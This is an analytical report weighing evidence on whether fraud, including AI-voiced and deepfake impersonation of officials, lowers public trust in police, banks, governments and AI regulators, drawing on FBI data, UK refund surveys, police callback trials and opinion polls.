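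People aged 60 and over made 27% of the complaints about government impersonation to the FBI in 2025 but accounted for 52% of the losses.

Most of these scammers accuse the victim of a crime and threaten arrest, according to the FBI. Claims about missed jury duty or a missed court date led to 6,833 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with an average loss of a little over $5,000. Another scheme targets immigrants, foreign students and members of ethnic communities. The scammers pose as foreign police or diplomats and threaten to have the victim extradited or to cancel their passport. Some wore fake uniforms and sat in mock government offices. This scheme led to 1,809 complaints, with an average loss of more than $77,000.

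The FBI says that AI now lets criminals appear as officials on video calls, which might replace the costumes and sets scammers use. But only 260 of the complaints about government impersonation in 2025 mentioned AI. Even allowing for victims who didn't notice that AI was used, the growth in this crime is not good evidence of AI's effects.

The best-known cases with AI voices involve more senior officials and a much smaller group of targets. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials, and the criminals wanted access to their accounts. That summer an impostor used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted foreign and American officials. According to a government cable quoted in Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate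 Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025), the campaign posed no direct cyber threat to the State Department, but information shared with a third party could be exposed if the targets were compromised.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists impersonations of White House staff, cabinet members, members of Congress and state officials. By December 2025 the FBI had traced this activity back to 2023. Criminals offered targets a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board, and sometimes asked them to transfer money. Ordinary citizens would learn of these messages only from the news, so any effect on public trust would have to come from that coverage.

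In July 2026 the FBI described an AI-generated video in which a senior FBI leader appeared to urge people to report fraud on a website that was a copy of the FBI complaint centre's own site. The fake site asked for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, then gave the visitor a reference number and a promise that someone would be in touch. People who used it would think they had reported the crime, and if no help came, they might blame the FBI for ignoring a complaint it never received.

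### What the rise in impersonation says about trust

Scams that impersonate federal officials rely on the authority people associate with institutions, as Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) points out. If the public had largely stopped believing messages from the government, these scams should have become less profitable. The average loss per complaint about them to the FBI was about $27,800 in 2023, $23,400 in 2024 and $24,600 in 2025, with no steady decline.

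That is only weak evidence that trust has survived. The average covers people who complained, and people who hang up at once seldom do. Scammers can also send more messages to make up for a lower success rate. A victim can obey a caller out of fear of arrest without trusting the police. Someone who thinks the police are corrupt may even be more inclined to believe that an officer wants money to drop a charge.

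### Whether people ignore genuine messages

Caroline Melear's commentary in Government Executive offers a hypothesis about behaviour but gives no count of unanswered official calls or texts and no comparison with earlier years. Even a clear fall in answered calls would not necessarily be due to fraud, since people also ignore unknown numbers to avoid sales calls.

A good test has to include both genuine and fake messages, because people can trust a fake or reject a genuine one. Suppose that, before a warning campaign, people reject 60 of every 100 fake notices and 10 of every 100 real ones. If they reject 90 of the fakes and 40 of the real ones afterwards, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, since they judge 150 of the 200 notices correctly both times. Reporting only the results for fakes would make the campaign look like a success and hide that people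 now ignore more genuine notices.

The FBI's advice includes both kinds of warning. In its May and December 2025 alerts, it told people not to assume that a message from a senior official is authentic, which encourages general doubt. It also suggested looking for distorted hands and listening closely to tone, but said that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to real ones and that AI content is often difficult to identify. Its advice to phone the person on a number found independently is more useful, and also lets people confirm genuine messages.

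Firm rules for spotting scams can also make people distrust genuine officials. The FBI says that the authorities will never phone or text people to demand payment or to ask for personal or sensitive information. The rule about payment is easy to apply, but the rule about information is harder because the FBI also says that staff from its local offices, or other police officers, will contact people who filed a complaint if they need to know more. A fraud victim who gets a call from a real agent about stolen money could reasonably conclude from the rule that the agent is a scammer.

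Measures against fraud can also affect people's dealings with government. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, announced stricter identity checks under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. According to Oommen and Sharma's *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), the agency stopped checking identity by phone for many services. People had to upload documents and selfies to an online system or visit an office, while the agency was closing offices. After protests it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Oommen and Sharma attribute some of the pressure for such checks to AI-made faces, voices and documents.

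Researchers studied what blind people and people with low vision experience when they have to prove their identity, since a selfie check is very hard for someone who cannot see the screen. Of 219 relevant Reddit posts, 91 were about impersonation and fraud, 52 were about failed logins, and 13 expressed distrust of government services because of identity checks. Only three posts mentioned AI as a threat, although the 16 people the researchers interviewed talked about it more.

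Thirteen posts are too few to show how common such distrust is, especially since the researchers searched for terms such as "social security fraud" and "social security delay", which people with complaints are more likely to use. The posts do illustrate a form of spillover that surveys of scam victims would miss, because the checks also affect people who have never spoken to a scammer.

### Experiments with fake images and recordings

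Experiments can show whether seeing a fake changes people's opinion of an institution, because researchers decide at random who sees it. *False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used an AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge, presented as a social media post. In June 2023 the researchers recruited 303 people in the United States and 310 in Singapore through an online panel. The post showed Americans a bridge in Detroit and Singaporeans one in the west of Singapore, while a comparison group in the experiment saw nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they did not trust the government to do the right thing.

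| Country | Average distrust after the fake image | Average distrust without it | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.48 | 3.19 | Difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04) |
| Singapore | 2.46 | 2.51 | No detectable difference (p = 0.71) |

The difference between the American groups is 0.24 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually describe as small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the image would be more distrustful about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

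Ahmed and colleagues suggest that there was no effect in Singapore because people there already trusted their government more, the country is small enough for residents to know whether a bridge has fallen, and its infrastructure seldom fails. These explanations are plausible, but the study does not firmly establish that the countries differ. A rough calculation from the published averages indicates that the difference between the two countries' effects could arise by chance between one time in twenty and one time in ten. The researchers also advise caution because the two images were not identical.

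A more important limitation for the question of AI is that the comparison group saw no picture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a fake from the effect of bad news. A real photograph of a collapsed bridge, or a line of text about one, might have raised distrust just as much. AI may have mattered only because it could produce the image without a real collapse. A better design would add one group that saw a real photograph of a collapse and another that saw an ordinary bridge. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and did not check whether people found the image realistic.

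Earlier studies disagreed about whether better reasoning skills protect people from deepfakes, so the researchers tested the question without predicting an answer. They found no sign of protection in either country, then tested whether education made a difference. Among Americans who had seen the image, those with more education expressed less distrust, while education made no detectable difference among those who had not seen it. That result was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05) and came after the first test had found nothing, so it needs repeating. Another weakness is that the study measured trust with a single question, which gives noisier results than several questions would.

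People expect governments to keep bridges standing, so a picture of a collapsed bridge suggests that the government failed. A fake call from the sheriff does not by itself suggest that the sheriff did anything wrong. The Madoff scandal was closer to the bridge collapse, because an adviser stole and a regulator missed it. News of a voice-cloning scam might have a similar effect if it included reports that officials had ignored warnings about the tool.

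Being told about a deception may also change people's attitudes. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) showed 951 people in Germany either authentic or deepfaked news as audio, video or 360-degree video. Participants rated the credibility of media before and after being told whether the news was real. Ratings fell among those who learned they had seen a fake in any format, but not among those who had seen authentic news.

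These participants lost nothing, but they had been deceived, so they resemble fraud victims more than bystanders. The result supports the idea that discovering the deception causes some of the harm. However, it concerns the credibility of media, and someone who doubts a news video may think no less of the government. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how long the doubt lasted.

Weikmann and colleagues also found that participants became less sure of their ability to tell real media from fake, even those who had seen only authentic news and so had not been deceived. Similarly, in Müller and Choong's online game, players in 2026 mistook real voices for fakes more often than players in 2021 did. People grew less certain about genuine material in both studies, but neither result shows that trust in any institution fell.

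## Whether a good response restores trust

If the response view is right, victims should lose trust in institutions only when those institutions treat them badly. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund many victims of APP fraud, and police in London and Israel have tried phoning victims whose cases they had closed. Refunds and personal calls generally left victims more satisfied. There is much less evidence that these victims later trusted the bank or the police more than other victims did.

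### What British victims said after losing money

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) has the most detailed evidence on refunds. The regulator oversees the networks that carry British bank transfers and wrote the refund rule for most of them, so it had an interest in the results. In August 2025, researchers surveyed 1,012 adults online, chosen to represent the UK. Only 73 of them had lost money to APP fraud since November 2024, just after the refund rule began, so the researchers recruited additional recent victims to reach 506.

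Victims rated how much they trusted eight kinds of institution to act in their interests if something went wrong with a payment. They also reported whether that trust had changed since the fraud. The trust figures in the last two columns include people who trusted an institution only "slightly".

| Institution | Victims who trust it more since the fraud | No difference | Trust it less | Victims who trust it now | All adults who trust it now |
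|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own bank | 42% | 47% | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| High-street banks | 35% | 54% | 9% | 88% | 86% |
| Digital payment services | 29% | 54% | 12% | 83% | 79% |
| Online-only banks | 23% | 53% | 7% | 67% | 55% |
| Police | 22% | 57% | 14% | 76% | 70% |
| Online retailers | 20% | 64% | 10% | 85% | 84% |
| Online marketplaces | 19% | 53% | 24% | 71% | 68% |
| Social media companies | 15% | 43% | 38% | 50% | 31% |

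Far more victims said they had gained trust in their bank than said they had lost it. Social media and online marketplaces both lost more trust than they gained, though the regulator named only social media as an exception in its summary. The police were the only public authority on the list, which included neither the government nor any regulator.

Refunds seem to increase victims' trust in their bank. Half of the victims who got at least some money back said they trusted their bank more than before, compared with 32% of those who got nothing. Victims without a refund were also more likely to say they trusted other people less (58%, against 49% of all victims), so a refund from a bank may limit this loss of trust.

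Satisfaction with how an institution handled the report followed a similar order. Of victims who reported the fraud to their bank, 77% were satisfied, compared with 55% of those who reported to the police and 45% of those who reported to the platform where the fraud took place. Among victims who reported to their bank and got a full refund, 74% were "very satisfied". Only 56 people reported to the police, so the true figure for the police could plausibly be from about 42% to 68%, and the gap between police and platforms may be due to chance.

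Asked what had mattered most to them afterwards, 68% of victims chose getting their money back and only 6% chose a police investigation. This favours the more expensive version of the response view, in which somebody has to repay the loss. The other two options were removing the online content that led to the fraud and jailing the criminal. But victims could not choose a sympathetic hearing, which most of the British victims in Button and colleagues' study had thought very important.

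### Why the answers may overstate what refunds do

Nobody measured these victims' trust before the fraud, so the reported changes rely on memory. The regulator found no significant difference in current trust between victims who received a refund and those who did not. If both groups had started with equal trust and refunds had raised it, the refunded group should now trust its banks more. Perhaps the refunded victims started with less trust, or perhaps "I trust my bank more" partly meant "my bank was helpful". A difference is also hard to detect when about nine in ten victims say they trust their own bank.

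Banks did not refund victims at random. About half of the victims who got nothing back had never asked for a refund, and 11% of those who hadn't asked gave distrust of their bank as a reason. For them, low trust may have led to the missing refund, rather than the reverse.

The figures for the police are even harder to explain by good treatment. Only 11% of victims had reported the fraud to the police, yet 22% said they trusted the police more, so at least half of those whose trust had risen had not reported the fraud to them. Some may have heard good things about the police elsewhere, and others may have given a generous answer. Generous answers could also have inflated the figures for banks.

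Most of the frauds were small, with about 60% of victims losing less than £200. Purchase fraud accounted for 56% of victims, who had paid for goods that did not exist or never arrived. Only 11% had sent money to someone posing as a relative or friend. Half of all victims agreed that the fraud had affected them very little. Only 86 people in the survey had lost more than £1,000, and people who lost their savings to a cloned voice might react very differently to a refund or the lack of one.

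The regulator's results on refunds may still be compatible with the RUSI survey, in which low-income victims reported reduced trust about as often whether or not they were fully refunded. The regulator published the effect of refunds on the share of victims whose trust rose, but not on the share whose trust fell. A refund might raise some customers' trust without restoring it among those who had already lost it. The RUSI question also covered online services, which a bank's refund would not make safer.

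The response view could plausibly explain why social media companies did worst in the regulator's survey, since a victim might get the money back from a bank but nothing from the platform that showed the fake advertisement. However, victims trusted social media companies more than the general public did (50% against 31%). The regulator suggests that trusting people may be more likely to fall for fraud. The victims were also younger than the general public, and younger people may be more comfortable with social media.

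### The refund rule and what it changed

Before October 2024, many large British banks followed a voluntary code on refunding victims of APP fraud. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while firms that had not signed refunded 17%. The new rule applies to every firm that provides the relevant accounts. It works as follows:

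- The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the firm that received the money covers half the cost.
- The bank may deduct up to £100 from a claim, and need not pay more than £85,000.
- A bank can refuse a customer who failed to take enough care, for example by ignoring relevant warnings. It cannot use this exception or the £100 deduction if the customer's vulnerability made it harder to avoid the scam.
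- International payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts fall outside the rule.

The last condition excludes some victims of AI-enabled fraud. A British parent who wired money abroad, as Deborah Del Mastro did, would have no right to a refund under the rule. Neither would many investors who bought cryptocurrency for a fake trading scheme.

Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with 2023, using data it gathered from firms that handle 95% of payments on the main network for instant transfers. The value of APP fraud was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

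Because the rule applied to every bank at once, there was no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier looked at how changes differed among firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This would be expected if the rule put most pressure on the worst performers, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year also tend to improve in the next without any new rule. Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. A Payment Systems Regulator statement on the evaluation goes further, attributing the whole £73 million to the policy.

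Some fraud may have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier could not tell how much of these increases the rule had caused.

Some critics had predicted moral hazard, in which customers who expect a refund become careless. Frontier found no evidence of this. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because a customer had been careless, and 0.5% because they had confirmed that the customer was lying about being a victim. But banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected more false claims than they could demonstrate. Only about a quarter of the public had heard of the rule, so customers might become more careless if more people knew about it.

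One of the rule's four aims was to make people more confident in instant transfers. Frontier did not measure this directly, and it found no evidence that the rule had increased confidence. It thinks any effect is likely to be small while so few people know about the rule. It still lists greater consumer confidence among the benefits it could not value in money, but this is more an expectation than a finding.

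The rule could also protect trust by preventing fraud. Frontier estimates there were about 34,800 fewer cases a year. If each case would have had a different victim, and 49% of those victims would have lost some trust in other people, the rule would prevent that loss for about 17,000 people a year. That is roughly 0.03% of British adults, far too few to affect a national survey.

Low awareness also affects who gets the credit. In the regulator's survey, 71% of victims had not heard of the rule. A customer who receives a refund without knowing that the rule required it will probably thank the bank. The regulator could then succeed without gaining any public trust, while banks gain trust for complying.

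The gap in trust between refunded victims and others seems to have narrowed. In the regulator's 2024 survey, before the rule, 57% of refunded victims trusted their bank more, compared with 23% of the rest. That 34-point gap fell to 18 points in 2025. Victims may now see a refund as an ordinary service rather than as generosity, but the change could also come from new question wording and more recent frauds.

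Official statements about the refund rate might raise expectations too high. The regulator says firms now refund 97% of claims the rule covers, but Frontier's figure for all APP losses is 65%. A customer who lost money through a cryptocurrency exchange would get no refund under the rule, and might reasonably feel misled after hearing the 97% figure on the news. Refund rates at individual firms also ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record cases differently.

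### What a phone call from the police can do

Police seldom recover the money that fraud victims lose, so a trial in which the police offer only attention is a more direct test of Tom Tyler's idea that fair treatment produces trust. Buchnik, Ariel and Itskovich (2024), in *Victims' satisfaction with police communication strategies in discontinued cases*, ran such a trial in southern Israel with people who had reported a crime online and whose cases the police had closed. They randomly chose some of these victims to receive an extra reassurance call, which the police designed around the principles of procedural justice.

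In telephone interviews afterwards, victims who had received the call were no more satisfied than those who had not, and did not feel that the police had treated them more fairly. The two groups also did not differ in their trust in the police, overall opinion of the police or sense of security. The trial was an especially direct test because it measured satisfaction and trust separately, but its main comparisons included fewer than 200 victims, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

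Some victims in both the treatment and control groups had already heard from an investigator. Buchnik and colleagues compared victims by the contact they had received. No form of contact raised trust, but victims whom an investigator had phoned were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated than those who had heard nothing. A letter alone made no difference, and the reassurance call added nothing to the investigator's call. The researchers had not assigned the investigators' calls at random, so the victims who received them may have differed in other ways.

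A larger trial in London had a clearer result for satisfaction. *Mind the Police Dissatisfaction Gap* (2022) covers 7,565 people who had reported theft of or from a vehicle and whose cases the police closed within 48 hours. All received the standard letter. Police also tried to phone a randomly chosen group and reached 2,744 of them. They sent victims a survey within a week. Among those who answered the survey, 62% of the group assigned a call were satisfied, compared with 40% of the others. The calls raised satisfaction most among victims from ethnic minorities, particularly those who had reported online.

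That is a large gain for a short phone call, but a victim can be pleased with how an officer handled one case and still have little confidence in the police in general. A survey sent within a week also cannot show whether the goodwill lasts. Victims who appreciated the call may have been more willing to fill in the survey, which would exaggerate the difference.

The benefit seems to depend on what victims expected. Clark, Ariel and Harinam's *How Should the Police Let Victims Down?* reports a second London trial, in which calls from local officers raised satisfaction among victims of bicycle theft but not among victims of vehicle theft. People who lose a car may expect an investigation, while people who lose a bicycle probably expect very little and are pleased to hear from anyone. If fraud victims react the same way, a call might please someone who lost £50 on a fake concert ticket and do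 little for someone who lost a pension.

These trials did not test calls to fraud victims specifically. *Mind the Police Dissatisfaction Gap* cites a 2016 study by Cross of phone calls to older fraud victims in Canada, which found greater satisfaction and less repeat victimisation after the calls. Cross's study was not a controlled trial, so it is weaker evidence that the calls caused the improvement.

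Calls to fraud victims also raise the problem that the caller could be another scammer, which is mostly not a concern with calls about stolen cars. In the London trial, about one in ten victims did not answer. Fraud victims might answer less often, and those who did might want proof that the officer was real before listening to reassurance. An officer could ask the victim to call back on the force's published number, but the call would lose some of the warmth that makes it better than a letter.

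The criminologist Wesley Skogan concluded that a bad encounter with the police lowers people's confidence in them more than a good one raises it. Other researchers have found that good encounters do raise confidence, so this is still disputed. If Skogan is right, the results of the trials are consistent with the interviews with fraud victims. The Australians whom an agency blamed or passed from office to office could have lost a lot of trust, even though a kind phone call would have gained little.

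The Israeli trial's result is close to the strongest kind of evidence against the response view, but the trial compared ordinary treatment with slightly better treatment. A more decisive trial would compare good treatment with being passed from one agency to another, as many fraud victims describe, and measure trust several months later. Deliberately mistreating one group would be unethical, but the police could introduce a better service in some areas before others and compare the results.

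### Confidence in the official response

People who have never needed help can still form an opinion of the authorities' response from news and hearsay. For the Home Office's *Public attitudes to cyber crime and fraud* (2025), Ipsos surveyed 2,178 people aged 16 to 75 in Great Britain, drawn from a panel recruited at random by address. Only 37% were confident that the government could protect the country from fraud, and 36% were confident in how the police and other law enforcement bodies respond to it. For cybercrime, the figures were 43% for the government and 32% for law enforcement.

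Ipsos did the interviews in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and two years before the refund rule, although the results came out in January 2025. Confidence was therefore already low before AI-enabled fraud became a common subject of public concern. The Home Office published the results as a one-off report, so they cannot be used to tell whether confidence has fallen since. The report also does not compare victims with other people.

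The British public appears to trust the police much more in the Payment Systems Regulator's survey, where 70% of adults said they would trust the police to act in their interests if a payment went wrong. The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap. The Home Office asked about results, while the regulator asked about good faith and counted an answer of "slightly" as trust. Someone can believe that the police mean well but won't catch the scammer.

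A considerate phone call is good evidence of an officer's intentions, but it gives a victim no reason to think the police are better at catching fraudsters. A refund shows that the system can produce a result, but it comes from the bank, not the authorities. If the public mainly doubts the authorities' competence, politeness alone is unlikely to change many minds, and officials would need to show that they stop fraud or recover money.

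### Singapore's high trust and heavy losses

Singapore, a country of about six million people, has lost more than S$4 billion to scams since 2019, according to Chua (2026) in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*. Yet the Singapore Police Force's *2025 Wrapped The SPF Edition* (2025) reports that 97% of respondents said they trust the police in a survey the force commissioned in 2024, when scam losses were about S$1.1 billion. This seems at first to contradict the idea that fraud lowers trust in the authorities.

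According to the force's announcement of that survey, *Public Perception Survey 2024* (Singapore Police Force, 2024), a private company would interview randomly selected people face to face. Random selection is a strength, but the interviewers carried a police letter authorising their work. Some people may hesitate to criticise the police to a visitor with such a letter, so the true level of trust could be lower than 97%.

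Academic researchers found a lower figure in 2020. The Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre in Singapore, surveyed 2,012 citizens and permanent residents for the World Values Survey, an international study of public attitudes. Malay Mail (2021) reported that about 87% were confident in the police, up from 79.1% in 2012. The researchers said this was the highest level in the world.

The official and academic figures support only a limited conclusion, that trust in the police was very high in a year of very heavy losses. They don't show that trust rose as scams spread. The rise from 79% to 87% is the only one that researchers measured consistently, and it ended in 2020, before most of the S$4 billion in losses. The 97% comes from a different survey with a different sponsor and question, so it doesn't extend that trend.

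National surveys of trust in Singapore's police reveal little about scam victims. Singapore recorded 51,501 scam cases in 2024, equal to less than 1% of the population, so even a complete loss of trust among victims would barely affect the results. The surveys are better evidence that scams have not greatly reduced trust among everyone else, but they cannot rule out a smaller effect, because trust might have been even higher without the scams. Singaporeans also have other reasons to trust their police. In the Gallup survey that the force cites, 98% of residents felt safe walking alone at night.

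The surveys also cannot show that a good response kept trust high, because they do not compare victims the police helped with victims they did not. Singapore has since had some success against scams. Cases fell by 27.6% in 2025 and losses fell to S$913.1 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). In the first half of 2026, cases fell by a further 14.4% from a year earlier and losses by 17.9%, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). If trust depends on results, trust in the police should rise, but a survey that already shows 97% has almost no room to record an increase.

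Because trust was already high, a fall would be easier to see, and one kind of scam could cause it. The Online Citizen reported that cases in which criminals posed as government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, while other scams declined. The 97% figure dates from before that rise. The force could test the erosion view by repeating the survey with the same questions and also asking whether people had received a fake official call and whether they would answer a real one.

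## Whether distrust reaches AI regulators and developers

Two in three Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI, and most feel the same about the companies that develop it. Doubts about the government grew between 2024 and 2026, while reported losses to fraud were rising. For fraud to be a cause of this distrust, people would have to connect it with AI and then hold regulators or developers responsible. The polls offer little sign of this, though the pollsters were mostly studying other things.

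### How confidence has changed in the United States

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In that survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Chance seldom produces a five-point change in surveys of this size. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years.

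These totals do not show the large shifts within each party. The table's figures come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, which groups people who lean towards a party with its supporters.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
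| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Other polls show smaller changes. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fox News found that the share of people confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. A three-point drop could easily be due to chance in a poll of ordinary size.

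In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) notes that trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. If AI scams had been steadily wearing down this trust, the latest figure should have been the lowest.

Trust fell most in the last year among adults under 30. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Fraud is an unlikely explanation, because Gallup's separate survey of scams found no difference in victimisation by age. Worry about jobs is a more plausible cause, because the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75%, the largest increase of any age group. The AI survey did not test either explanation.

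The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 respondents answered "too little" (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). In June and July, 68% did (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most respondents took part both times. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about seven, so opinion may not have changed.

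Opinions about AI can change much faster than that. Over the same four months, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. People may react more strongly to a building planned for their own area than to the general question of regulation. If so, a scam that affected someone's family might change their opinion more than news about AI does, but the survey cannot show this.

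The researchers also asked how people expected AI to affect 13 areas of life over ten years, but fraud was not among them. The closest area was personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact and only 6% a positive one, the worst balance of the 13. In Pew's survey, 71% thought wider use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Many Americans therefore associate AI with a danger closely related to fraud, since criminals often use stolen personal details to commit it. But people can fear for their data without having been defrauded or blaming a regulator.

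Onora O'Neill judges trust by what people do, and by that test trust in AI companies may be higher than these answers suggest. Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, compared with a third in 2024, though it had changed the wording of the question. The share with doubts about companies stayed at 59% over the same period, so many people must be using products from companies they say they do not trust. However, chatbots are often free, and some people use them because their work requires it. Looking up a recipe with a chatbot also takes much less trust than believing that its maker will keep scammers out.

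### Why the change of president explains more than fraud does

Doubts about the government rose five points overall, but they rose 20 points among Democrats and fell nine points among Republicans. A Democrat was president in 2024, and a Republican had been in office for a year by February 2026. Supporters of both parties had more confidence in the government to regulate AI when their own party was running it.

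Fraud alone cannot explain why Democrats became less confident while Republicans became more confident. If scams had lowered trust across the country, Republicans' confidence should have fallen too, or at least not risen.

The timing also points to the change of president. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after the new president took office, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The survey asked about trust instead of confidence, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, the parties had already swapped places, and a gradual accumulation of scams would not have reversed them so quickly.

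Fraud may have had a smaller effect on both parties that was mostly hidden by the change of president. If that change moved the parties by equal amounts in opposite directions, it would account for 14.5 points in each party and leave a shared 5.5-point rise in doubt, which fraud could partly explain.

There is no good reason, though, to assume that the two parties' supporters moved by equal amounts. Losing power may worry one side more than winning it reassures the other, and Democrats may have disliked what the new administration did about AI. The same calculation for companies leaves a shared fall in doubt of only half a point. If AI scams had turned people against AI in general, they should have lost confidence in the companies that make it as well.

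Pew also found that Democrats became more doubtful about companies and Republicans became less doubtful, even though elections don't change who runs a company. People may associate the AI industry with the president's party, in which case some distrust of developers is also political. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026. Both findings can be true because Pew's comparison begins a year earlier and its question covers developing AI as well as using it.

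Views on how the government handles AI do not divide entirely along party lines. Majorities of Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the first survey that the government had done too little on AI. Respondents also judged whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate, would have handled various issues better than President Trump. The gap between the parties on AI regulation was large, at 65 points, but it was the smallest on any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

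The poll questions also refer to "the government" rather than the bodies that oversee AI. Someone who has no confidence in the US government may be thinking of the president or Congress, and may never have heard of the FTC's powers over AI companies. Pew's question does not cover California or New York, which have both passed laws on the most advanced models. When the Pennsylvania researchers asked who should lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Those who were not sure are unlikely to have a settled view of a particular state office.

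### Confidence outside the United States

Americans are more doubtful than people in many other countries. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that across 25 countries surveyed in 2025, a median (the middle country's figure) of 55% had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, while 32% did not. The share with at least some trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and was about two-thirds or more in several countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Australia.

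Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in the EU was only slightly higher in its member states (a median of 54%) than elsewhere (48%). These answers are about the EU as a whole, of which the AI Office is a small part.

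In the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a Ukrainian news article. This was the lowest share of any country in the comparison, and the average was 54%. The data must come from a different survey than Pew's, because Greece had a lower figure in Pew's.

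A single survey cannot show whether trust is falling, let alone whether fraud is the reason. To use differences between countries as evidence, researchers would need to know how much fraud each country suffers and how much its people trust their government in general. Greeks who doubt that their country can regulate AI, for example, may also doubt its ability to regulate other things.

### How large a fall fraud could cause

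A worked example shows how much of Pew's five-point change victims could account for. It makes three assumptions:

- In one year, 5.8% of adults lose money to a scam. This is close to the 6% that Gallup found.
- Among these victims, the share who trust the government to regulate AI falls by 12 percentage points. This figure is invented.
- Nobody else changes their mind.

If trust falls by 12 points among the 5.8% of adults who were defrauded, national trust falls by about 0.7 points, a seventh of the change Pew found. To explain the rest, trust would also have to fall by about 4.6 points among all other adults.

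Changing the invented figure makes little difference. At most 38% of adults had any real confidence in the government to regulate AI in 2024. If victims were as likely as other adults to have this confidence, and all who had it lost it, a year's fraud would lower the national share by about 2.2 points. Even in this extreme case, fraud would explain less than half of the change.

Even the 0.7 points is too high, because it leaves out people defrauded before the first poll. Millions of Americans were already losing money to fraud in 2024, so the 62% who doubted the government then included recent victims. If victims regain their trust after about two years, as the Chinese panel study suggests, new victims replace those who have recovered. A constant rate of fraud therefore keeps trust lower than it would otherwise be, but does not make it fall further. For fraud to lower trust between two polls,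 either more people must be defrauded than before or each fraud must reduce trust by more.

The next table compares several scenarios, all of which assume that trust falls 12 points among victims and doesn't change among anyone else. The two-year scenarios also assume that no one is a victim in both years.

| What happens to fraud and to victims | Fall in national trust between polls |
|---|---|
| The same share of adults is defrauded every year, and victims recover after two years | None |
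| The share defrauded each year rises from 4.8% to 5.8%, and victims recover after two years | 0.2 points |
| Fraud begins after the first poll, and 5.8% are defrauded in one year | 0.7 points |
| The share is 5.8% every year, victims never recover, and two years pass between polls | 1.4 points |
| Change that Pew measured | 5 points |

Any large effect would therefore have to come from people who were not defrauded. A 4.6-point loss among them is possible, since scam attempts are so common and the Madoff case showed that a fraud can alarm people who lost nothing. But such alarm would not easily explain why Republicans became more confident in the government.

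The example also understates the importance of the damage to victims. In the United States, a fall of 0.7 points would represent nearly two million adults.

### Whom experts and the public hold responsible

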